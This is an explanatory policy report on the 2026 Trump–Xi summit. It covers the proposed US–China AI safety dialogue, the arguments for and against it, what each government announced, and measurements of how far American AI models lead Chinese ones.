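Few Americans believed Trump's claim, repeated since January, that the United States was ahead of China in AI. Even among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 30% told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced, and only 17% picked the United States. In a YouGov poll that worded the question differently, 48% of respondents rated American AI research better than average or the best in the world, and 48% said the same of China's. Bessent's argument rests on a large American lead, which the public did not see in either poll.

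Americans were more open to dealing with China in general than to sharing AI with it. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to want closer relations, at 34% and 35%. They may be reluctant to share AI because they suspect that any help would reach the Chinese military. In a May survey of 1,000 people by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 70% chose the view that the Communist Party controls both companies and the army, so helping one can help the other. But neither of YouGov's questions about relations and research asked about safety talks, and someone could reasonably oppose sharing research with China while wanting to agree on precautions.

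Support for safeguards at home was broad, though it varied with the wording:

- In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, against 2 in 10 who preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.
- The survey firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in early April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and the lead itself. A majority chose stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
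- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on 1,007 likely voters polled on June 10 and 11, of whom 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

The Fox question probably overstated support for caution, since few people will say they are against being careful. Change Research's question was a harder test because it made voters choose between safety and the American lead, and most picked safety. These voters weren't indifferent to the race, since the same firm had found in March 2025 that a majority wanted to keep that lead and slow China down.

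Bessent's account of the talks suits such a public quite well. He offered guardrails and promised to keep the U.S. lead in AI, with American values built in, so that nobody could accuse him of giving China anything. Trump mostly emphasized the lead when he described the talks.

### Does a lead make a rival more willing?

Bessent's remark about China being "this far ahead of us" weakens his own argument. If he meant that Americans would refuse to negotiate from so far behind, then the Chinese, who by his account are that far behind, should refuse now. If he meant that the Chinese wouldn't bother to negotiate from so far ahead, then the Americans shouldn't bother now. Either way, a general rule about leaders and followers doesn't support his conclusion. He needs a reason specific to this case, such as a danger that both countries face or a belief that the United States can be trusted with a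 lead and China cannot. The phrase "U.S. values" suggests the second, but that is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

The effect of America's lead depends on what the guardrails would limit. If the two countries agreed to cap how powerful their models could become, the country behind would give up its chance to catch up, so a bigger American lead would make China less willing to sign. Trump's answers on the flight home suggest the same. A reporter cited a Pentagon estimate that China had 600 nuclear weapons and was heading for 1,500, still far fewer than the United States has. Trump reported a very positive response on reducing arsenals but no commitment, according to the Senate Democrats' transcript. China, which is also behind on chips, was passing up the H200 to develop its own.

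Neither comparison is exact, because nuclear arsenals raise their own problems and avoiding dependence on an American supplier is different from rejecting a safety rule. The 2024 Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation asked for an end to export controls, are a closer match. A country that is behind may well agree to talk, but it is likely to ask for help catching up in return.

Bessent's argument is much stronger for the guardrails he described. Keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists does not require either country to slow down, and it protects China from attacks using American models that it can't yet match, so an American lead could make China more willing to cooperate. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the people the protocol is supposed to stop can download them too. If Chinese models become as capable as Mythos, a serious protocol might require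 Chinese companies to stop releasing the weights of their best ones. They would lose users abroad, while the rule would have little effect on American companies, which mostly keep their best models closed.

China could also wait. If it is only months behind, as PolitiFact's experts thought, it might prefer to negotiate later as an equal, with more say over whose practices the two countries "roll out to the world". The risk is that a criminal group might get hold of a powerful model before then.

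## The cases made for and against AI talks with China

Few of the politicians and researchers who took a public position on AI talks with China in 2026 opposed holding them. They disagreed mostly about whether the talks should produce an exchange of technical methods, a formal agreement, or nothing in writing. Several apparent opponents recommended talks with a narrow scope.

### Dangers that neither country can contain alone

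Bessent had argued that powerful models in the wrong hands threatened both countries, and that the United States could hold talks because it was ahead. Researchers who welcomed the talks also cited the shared danger but seldom mentioned the American lead. Singer thought talks had a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese researchers had begun to study the same extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's.

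Singer wanted officials to begin with testing. Developers look for dangerous abilities by having "red teams" try to make a model misbehave, but the methods are new and mostly not standardized, and users still discover abilities after release. The two countries could compare how they organize these teams. Singer would have each country withhold some information, including the prompts it uses to draw out sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge it feeds into models.

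In late April, three American researchers went to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss a different danger, loss of control, in which AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that working with China on such risks "is not a concession. It is a strategic choice." They argued that if Americans stayed out of these conversations, the risk would be just as large and other people would write the rules.

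Chinese scholars made similar arguments around the time of the summit. The newsletter aisafetychina summarized several of them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former chief cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, described a similar case in which a plane goes down, or an air-defense system that uses some AI malfunctions, and nobody can say what happened. Both governments then have less time to calm things down than they used to. This danger doesn't involve terrorists, and a phone line would help even if the two governments completely distrusted each other.

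Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested smaller steps, such as exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI accident. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua colleague, wanted to extend the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute offered an explanation of why Beijing would want talks for its own sake. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. Being behind therefore gives China a reason to talk, though Bessent never quite said so. Lee also noted that Beijing sees AI agents as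 a chance to leap ahead, so she expected it to write rules and speed up at the same time.

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* was the most detailed reply. McGuire, who had led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, accepted that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries. But he thought Beijing cared more about falling further behind, based on how the Chinese delegation had behaved in Geneva. Singer also knew about Geneva but thought China had changed since. Neither had much evidence. McGuire was generalizing from a single meeting two years earlier, and Singer from the work of one laboratory, which may not show what Chinese diplomats would say in a negotiation.

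### Kim, Lankford and Blumenthal

Semafor asked senators about AI talks with China in a short debate after the summit, and found that their views did not split cleanly by party. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who once worked at the State Department, said the two most powerful countries needed "some baseline relationship". He was worried about where AI was heading and was "not opposed" to talks, but wanted to know more about what they would involve.

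James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration and said that AI would threaten China's culture just as it would America's. He hoped for "some kind of international agreement," whereas Bessent had spoken only of a protocol on best practices.

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said there was "always the possibility" of a useful channel but that he could not see the path to one. He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

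Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, took nearly the opposite view in July. She said talks gave Americans "visibility into where China is going", according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Without them, Americans would find it harder to understand Chinese weaknesses, "much less how to exploit" them. Her case for talks does not depend on goodwill or a shared danger. But Chinese officials could also learn secrets from the talks, which was Blumenthal's worry, so her argument works only if the United States learns more than it gives away. Chinese officials who heard her argument might also send people who say very little.

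### Whether Beijing would keep its word

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Bessent, Kratsios and three other officials during the summit. Banks (2026) called it "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the agenda but rejected a "grand bargain" or anything like an arms control treaty. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of a "long history of deception", and he thought AI promises would be harder to monitor than nuclear ones, which America's adversaries had often broken anyway.

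The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the same case from history. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* described two treaties that hurt the countries that obeyed them:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. The limits seemed to work for about a decade. Japan then pulled out in 1934 and built as it liked, while the other navies had spent years planning around limits that no longer bound their rival.
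- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

Compliance looks harder to verify for AI than in either case. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and a laboratory that obeys a treaty looks much like one that is cheating.

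McGuire also argued that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that China's leaders have never had a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators made no progress until that crisis frightened them, and nine months later the two countries signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests.

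MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, replied to McGuire that the talks did not need to be a negotiation. Technical experts from each government would regularly describe the risks they saw and how they handled them. Each country would then take precautions for its own reasons, so neither would have a promise to break. Their model was the Lima statement. Biden and Xi both already wanted people, not AI, to control nuclear weapons, so they had to negotiate only when and how to say so.

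This reply is a little unfair to McGuire. He had told Trump not to seek an agreement in Beijing, but he did want narrow talks first and an agreement later, once China had more reason to keep it. The Brookings paper accepted the narrow talks but opposed making a treaty their goal.

Banks proposed that officials use the talks to ask China to match any US policy that would be good for American security even if China cheated. Requiring companies to report any theft of a model's weights would qualify, because it would benefit Americans whatever China did. A cap on how powerful models may become would not, because the United States would fall behind if only it complied.

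The rule is sensible, and it puts a China hawk's position close to that of two writers who wanted more cooperation. It also excludes every precaution worth taking only if a rival does the same, such as delaying a new model for several extra months of testing. Talks could make the most difference to these precautions, since each country would take the others anyway. But agreeing to them would require Washington to rely on a Chinese promise, which Banks was unwilling to do.

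### Slower companies and chips for promises

R Street worried more that friendly talks would gradually lead to limits on American companies, which could help other countries catch up. It disliked the choice of Bessent for this reason, warning that finance ministries like to leave summits with frameworks and commitments and that the Treasury had "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety."

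Banks thought the most important threshold was AI that does AI research better than people do, because such systems could improve themselves faster and faster. He wrote that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC." If he is right, even a delay of a few months near the threshold could lose the United States the race. But in the same letter he said it was unresolved whether people could keep powerful systems under control, which is the best reason for slowing down. He called winning the race while handling the dangers a "dual mandate" and did not say which should take priority if they conflicted.

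Not every American company opposed international rules. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters during the week of the summit that he favored a global system for governing AI that could include China, Axios reported. He was not accepting any particular limit, which is harder than favoring such a system in general.

The American participants mostly agreed about chips. Singer rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese promises. McGuire and the two Brookings writers wanted to keep export controls out of the talks. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, opposed letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips. McGuire thought China saw Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

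They disagreed about what to do with the controls in the meantime. McGuire wanted to close every loophole. He estimated that Chinese companies would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026, and that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argued that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would be glad to negotiate and too afraid of being caught to cheat.

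Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described the same situation as a trap in which, according to the newsletter's summary, the harder each country seeks safety through a technological advantage, the less safe both may become. Kyle Chan of Brookings agreed that the controls were slowing Chinese laboratories, but he said they had also pushed China to build an entire chip industry of its own, so the pressure may weaken over time.

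McGuire's plan also has an outcome that his fellow skeptics might not like. He imagines that a frightened China would negotiate to win "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", but R Street opposed enforceable limits of any kind.

MacCarthy and Schonander's more modest plan also has a weakness. They warned against using the talks to press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold it back and because Washington encourages American companies to release such models. They preferred that the two countries work together to make open models safer, which they admitted was an unsolved technical problem. Until somebody solves it, the talks they propose would do little to keep the models away from criminals, which was Bessent's stated purpose.

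### Guardrails that nobody can check

Other critics objected less to the talks than to how little Trump said about them. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed 'Standard' AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* replied, "There are no standard guardrails." The United States had a patchwork of state laws, of which California's were the most ambitious, and a voluntary federal risk framework. China had published more detailed guidance on risks, but it was also voluntary.

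Mark Esposito, a professor of technology policy, put the objection more carefully in the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026). He concluded from Trump's answers on the plane that the two governments had not yet worked out what problem they were trying to solve. The United States talked about catastrophic misuse, while China mostly wanted to close the gap.

He also gave the best defense of the vagueness, arguing that a loose conversation commits neither government, so both can begin it without giving up the competition, and that written frameworks usually come later. Scholars at Fudan University likewise thought the summit mattered because it kept a dialogue going, and did not expect it to settle existing differences.

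That is a reasonable defense of how two rival governments might begin, but Americans still cannot judge whether their president has achieved anything, because they cannot tell whether Xi has kept a promise that nobody has described. Talks that start out vague can also stay that way. Esposito pointed out that nuclear negotiations eventually produced treaties that inspectors could verify, while years of talks about hacking gave governments a common vocabulary but few agreed limits. He was not sure which of these the AI talks would resemble.

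Some supporters of talks proposed measures that an outsider could check, such as Xiao's joint exercises. In September, 17 senators, including Maria Cantwell of Washington, asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. They wanted standards for testing and monitoring models, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both countries complied, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

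This would satisfy Gizmodo but alarm Banks, because the more exactly a guardrail is defined, the more it resembles the arms control that he thought China would cheat on. Skeptics worried least about exchanges in which experts only describe their methods, but those would also give the public the least to check.

### A contest between two countries

On June 5, a reporter from CCTV, China's state broadcaster, asked about Western commentary that AI had become a contest between China and the United States. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, answered that AI "should not be owned by major countries" or dominated by rivalry, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). She called AI "a new frontier for all humanity" and promoted China's plans for governing it. Neither she nor the reporter mentioned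 Trump, but her answer conflicts with his remark two weeks earlier that the two countries were fighting for AI.

The strongest version of this objection is that people who had no say may bear the consequences. If someone uses a model to attack hospitals, the hospitals may be in Kenya or Peru, where voters had no part in deciding how carefully developers tested the model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (UN News, 2026). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes how India had promoted "middle powers" as a third path at its own AI summit before Trump went to Beijing.

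Other leaders also spoke about AI at the United Nations on September 22, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Emmanuel Macron of France said every region should have its own computing power and language models. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". They were not responding to Trump's May remarks, and their complaints differed from Mao's. Lula criticized companies, and Macron did not object to a race as such, since he said France would join the race to build frontier models.

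Chan and Edelman doubted that "race" was the right word. In their view, American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can), while China mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. A country can be ahead in one and behind in the other.

Mao's own government, however, had just announced talks between the two countries, on May 19. Some Chinese scholars were more open about the reasons for such talks. In an essay published as Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and resources to lead other countries toward effective rules. Singer and the 17 senators held much the same view. The senators wrote that whatever guardrails the two countries developed would become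 a standard for the world.

Beijing was also competing to write the rules. On July 16, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led AI organization in Shanghai, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that the organization had 38 members a month later, and that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. Xi said that AI should be a symphony and not "a solo performance by a single country", wording that would still allow two countries to dominate.

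The argument could be right even though it serves China's interests. The two governments can reasonably talk first about a danger that comes mostly from their own companies. Setting the rules for everyone else is harder to justify, and Bessent's promise to "roll those out to the world" suggests he had something like that in mind.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Who should have a say in AI rules is a question of values, which measuring Chinese or French models can't settle. Mao said that AI should not belong to those in the lead, which could be true however far ahead they are. She never disputed that other countries were behind. People who agree on the facts may also disagree about how much danger to accept to stay ahead. Banks was willing to accept a good deal because he thought China getting there first would be worse.

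Whether China would cheat is a factual question, but nobody can answer it until China has made a promise to keep or break. The same goes for whether its officials would take more from the talks than they gave. Three other factual questions bear on nearly all of these positions, and there is already evidence on each:

- Did Trump and Xi agree to anything on AI in May? If they did, the complaint about vagueness is mostly about how Trump talks. If they did not, it applies to the talks themselves.
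- How large is the American lead? McGuire put it at eight months, while Esposito cited Stanford researchers who found that the gap had effectively closed. Bessent's confidence and McGuire's plan both need a lead that is large or that Washington can enlarge.
- Do safeguards slow the country that adopts them? If careful testing costs a developer a few days, R Street has little to fear from it. If it costs months, Americans would have to choose between the two halves of Banks's dual mandate.

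## Whether Trump and Xi agreed to anything on AI in May

Trump and Xi very probably agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, but there is no good evidence that they agreed on any rule, limit or safeguard. China announced the talks on May 19, five days after Bessent said on American television that they were coming. The White House left AI out of its published list of results, and Trump did not mention a dialogue in any of his three answers on the subject between May 15 and May 21.

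### Discussing AI, agreeing to talk and agreeing on rules

Two leaders can discuss a subject without promising anything. If they agree to hold talks, their officials have to meet, but neither country has to change how it builds or uses AI. An agreement on rules commits each government to do something, such as test models before release, or to refrain from something.

Under Biden, the two countries took a year to get from agreeing to talk to agreeing on anything of substance. The Americans called the Geneva round "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the round produced no joint statement, joint project or rules. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came six months after Geneva.

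### What each government announced, and when

Bessent spoke first, on May 14. In the transcript from CNBC (2026), he described both the talks and the protocol as still to come. He didn't explain whether by "protocol" he meant a formal document or just a routine that officials follow, and he didn't say that China had accepted one.

China's first accounts of the summit did not mention AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published at 3 p.m. on May 14, names six areas for closer cooperation: the economy and trade, health, agriculture, tourism, people-to-people ties and law enforcement. If AI came up that evening, as Trump told Baier, this account appeared too early to include it.

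That can't explain everything the ministry published on Friday. Its morning summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. President Donald Trump's Visit to China* (2026), refers to "a series of new common understandings" without naming AI. *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), its account of the Zhongnanhai meeting, doesn't mention AI either. Shortly before midnight, the ministry published a long account of the summit, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Wang covered subjects including the war in Ukraine and an invitation for 50,000 young Americans to study in China, and he named two new bodies, a board of trade and a board of investment, but he did not mention an AI dialogue.

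A Japanese broadcaster, TV Asahi, had asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that same day whether the leaders' talks had produced any outcomes on AI. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied only that everyone should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026). His vague answer probably didn't mean no, because he was equally general at the same briefing about the 200 Boeing jets, an order China later confirmed.

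Trump was less guarded on the flight home. He first spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails", then said "We're going to work together". He gave no date and described no agreement.

The White House fact sheet on the summit, published on May 17, does not mention AI. Besides the aircraft and farm goods, it lists Chinese commitments to renew the expired listings of more than 400 American beef plants, resume imports of some poultry, and address shortages of rare earths and other minerals. It calls the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. It also covers matters outside trade, including Iran, North Korea and the two countries' promise to support each other as hosts of the G20 and APEC summits.

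China changed its answer two days later. CCTV asked Guo about reports that the two countries had discussed AI regulation and "agreed to have dialogue and cooperation". In a reply published by China's Foreign Ministry, Guo said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". He named no topic, date or official for the dialogue. He also said that the two countries "need to work together" on AI, but he did not say that they had agreed to cooperate. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also reported agreement only on the dialogue.

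In an interview with Reuters in Paris that day, Bessent ranked the AI protocol with the arrangements on trade and investment as the summit's most important achievements, though officials would discuss all three in later negotiations (Lawder, 2026). He expected consultations on AI guardrails to begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant between June 16 and July 14. aisafetychina noted that China had not confirmed that timetable. By July, the plan was for a first meeting in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

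| Date | Who spoke | What they said was agreed on AI | Subject named | Date or lead official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, first readout | Nothing | None | None |
| May 14 | Bessent, to CNBC | Talks and a protocol, both still to come | Best practices; keeping models from non-state actors | None |
| May 15 | Trump, on the plane | "Possibly working together", then "going to work together" | "Standard guardrails" | None |
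| May 15 | Guo Jiakun | Nothing confirmed | AI "for good and for all" | None |
| May 15 | Wang Yi | Nothing | None | None |
| May 17 | White House fact sheet | Nothing | None | None |
| May 19 | Guo Jiakun | A government-to-government dialogue | AI in general | None |
| May 19 | Bessent, to Lawder | A protocol, still to be discussed | Keeping models from non-state actors | Consultations to start in four to eight weeks |
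| May 21 | Trump, in the Oval Office | Nothing; he confirmed only a discussion | Safeguards, in the reporter's question | None |

The American and Chinese accounts agree only that officials would meet to talk about AI. The evidence for this is fairly good, because Bessent said so while the summit was still going on, and Beijing would have had little reason to confirm an American official's claim about Xi if it were false. Geopolitechs also counted Trump's interview with Baier as informal confirmation, which is generous given the doubts Trump expressed there.

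The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described Guo as "confirming previous remarks" by Bessent. Guo confirmed the talks but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. China may have wanted a broader agenda than Bessent did. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to aisafetychina. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the governments still had to settle who would attend, how to approach open-source models, and whether to discuss China's access to American models.

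The complaint that Trump's guardrails were empty applies to the talks as well as to his description of them. As of the evening of May 21, none of these statements included any promise by either country to do anything about AI, apart from attending a meeting.

### Why the White House may have left AI out

Perhaps the fact sheet was simply meant to advertise deals. Its title refers to results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and Liu (2026) observed in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington advertised deals after the summit while Beijing advertised a doctrine. The omission of fentanyl supports this reading. Fox News reported that the White House said on May 14 that the presidents had stressed the need to stop the chemicals used to make the drug from reaching the United States. The fact sheet released three days later doesn't mention fentanyl,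 so a subject could evidently matter to both presidents and still be left out.

The two boards count against this explanation because they were also promises of future meetings, and neither government had explained how they would operate, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). If the White House thought a plan for trade meetings was worth announcing, it could have added a line about a plan for AI meetings. Bessent grouped the two boards and the AI meetings together only two days later.

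Alternatively, the two governments may not have settled the matter by May 17. The presidents might have agreed in general terms, leaving officials to work out what they could announce. This would also explain why Wang Yi named the boards but not the dialogue, which a theory about the White House's publicity cannot explain. But the only evidence for it is the timing, and it fits poorly with Guo's statement that the leaders reached their agreement during the visit.

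The White House may also have wanted to avoid an awkward subject. The fact sheet omits Taiwan and Ukraine and doesn't refer directly to tariffs, as The Asia Group pointed out. AI talks with China could have been awkward too, because Republicans such as Banks were already warning against a grand bargain. But if the administration wanted to keep the talks quiet, it was odd for its treasury secretary to promote them on television and then to Reuters.

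Trump's own failure to mention the dialogue on May 21 may have a different cause. He did not always describe the results as his officials or the Chinese did. According to the Senate Democrats' transcript, he told reporters on the plane that he and Xi "didn't discuss tariffs", but Wang said that day that their trade teams had worked on tariff reductions, among other matters. Officials may also have handled the AI dialogue, and Trump may have remembered mainly the conversation about who was ahead. Or he may have just answered the question he was asked.

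### Reports of an AI pact

Trump and Xi did not sign an AI pact in Beijing. The Next Web reported this in its headline on May 15, and neither government published anything over the following week that described a signing or an agreed text.

Some other coverage implied that a protocol already existed. CNBC (2026) opened its story on the Bessent interview by saying that the two countries had "unveiled a protocol", but the next paragraph quoted Bessent as saying "We're going to set up a protocol". Lawder's Reuters report on the same interview kept the future tense.

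*Nvidia's H200 chips discussed as US and China agree on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's answers on the plane as commitments. It said the leaders had agreed to address risks in biology, "nuclear energy" and cyber security. This was a garbled version of the reporter's list, to which Trump had answered "Could be". The article also listed health and the military as risks, though Trump had named both as benefits.

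Even an account written for a pro-Trump think tank, the America First Policy Institute, was more cautious about the outcome. In *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, Salvador (2026) wrote that the president had taken "major steps toward agreements". But Salvador, too, presented the reporter's three categories as part of what Trump said he had discussed with Xi.

The result was just as easy to understate. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper from June 3, lists the summit's outcomes from the White House fact sheet and Wang's briefing. Both predate Guo's announcement, so neither list includes the AI dialogue.

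## How far America leads China, and how far others trail

Trump's claim that the United States was leading China "by a lot" was true of computing power and private investment in May 2026, but it exaggerated the lead in models, which was a matter of months. His claim that other countries were "way, way behind" is true of frontier models but not of making AI chips, for which the United States and China both depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

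### Ways to measure a lead

Researchers usually measure the gap between models in months. They take the best Chinese model, find the first American one that did equally well on the same tests, and count the time between the two. A lead can also mean having more computing power, attracting more investment, or using AI more widely.

The size of the gap depends on which of these measures is used. A developer with few chips can stay close to the leaders by training efficiently or copying a rival's outputs, and a country with no frontier model can still use other people's. Trump never said which kind of lead he meant.

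| Measure | US leading China "by a lot" | Others "way, way behind" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of released models | Exaggerated; the lead is a few months | Very probably true |
| Computing power | True | True of each country alone |
| Private investment | True | True next to the US; Britain is level with China in venture capital |
| Use | Not established | Doubtful |
| Making AI chips | True, with foreign help | False for Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea |

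### American and Chinese models in May 2026

Two weeks before the summit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model the center had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI gave the models nine sets of tasks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities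 and difficulties that best fitted the results, counting the five areas equally.

The comparison measured ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model included, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 varied widely by test. They tied at 96% on one mathematics contest, and DeepSeek V4 was five or six points behind on the science tests. But DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, and 46% of the abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 79%.

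DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that the models could not have seen in training. But CAISI estimated the hacking score from only part of the test, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

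The estimates that Tuquero collected in January for PolitiFact's Half True rating varied widely:

- David Sacks, then Trump's own AI adviser, had said in June 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six months.
- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match each new best American model in roughly six to 18 months.
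- The research group Epoch AI had found an average lag of seven months since 2023.
- Jensen Huang said China was "nanoseconds" behind, though he had chips to sell there.

PolitiFact gave Trump credit for the large American advantage in chips, and counted China's electricity supply and its many trained researchers against the claim.

Some measurements suggest that there was hardly any gap. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March and that China had "nearly erased" the lead. This is probably the finding that Esposito cited. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the difference at around 3%. But such percentages depend heavily on the scale. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5. A gap in months is easier to interpret because it measures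 how long one country has had an ability that the other lacks.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. CAISI compared only publicly available models, so it did not count Mythos. In May, America's true lead in hacking, the ability that had prompted the talks, was therefore probably longer than eight months. Chinese companies may also have had better unreleased models, but outsiders could not measure them.

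### The gap by December 2026

On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale. Raschka (2026) calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first closed model to reach Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests, which was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same score earlier with private models.

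The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. Measured this way, it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Even 64 days slightly overstates how far behind Moonshot was, because the company had been selling access to the model since October 23, 12 days before anyone could download it, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). On the scores Willison quoted that day, from a different index, Kimi was ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

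China leads in open-weight models. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than China's Kimi.

Epoch AI estimates somewhat longer gaps, which vary by skill. In May, its *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI put the gap at about seven months in September on a visual reasoning test using photographs of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October for hacking. These figures approximate the gap between China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese, and they would overstate it if a Chinese company had a stronger closed model.

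Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which also leak into training data. CAISI's results on DeepSeek V4 fit this pattern. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, though Kimi is newer than any model CAISI or Epoch AI tested for these figures.

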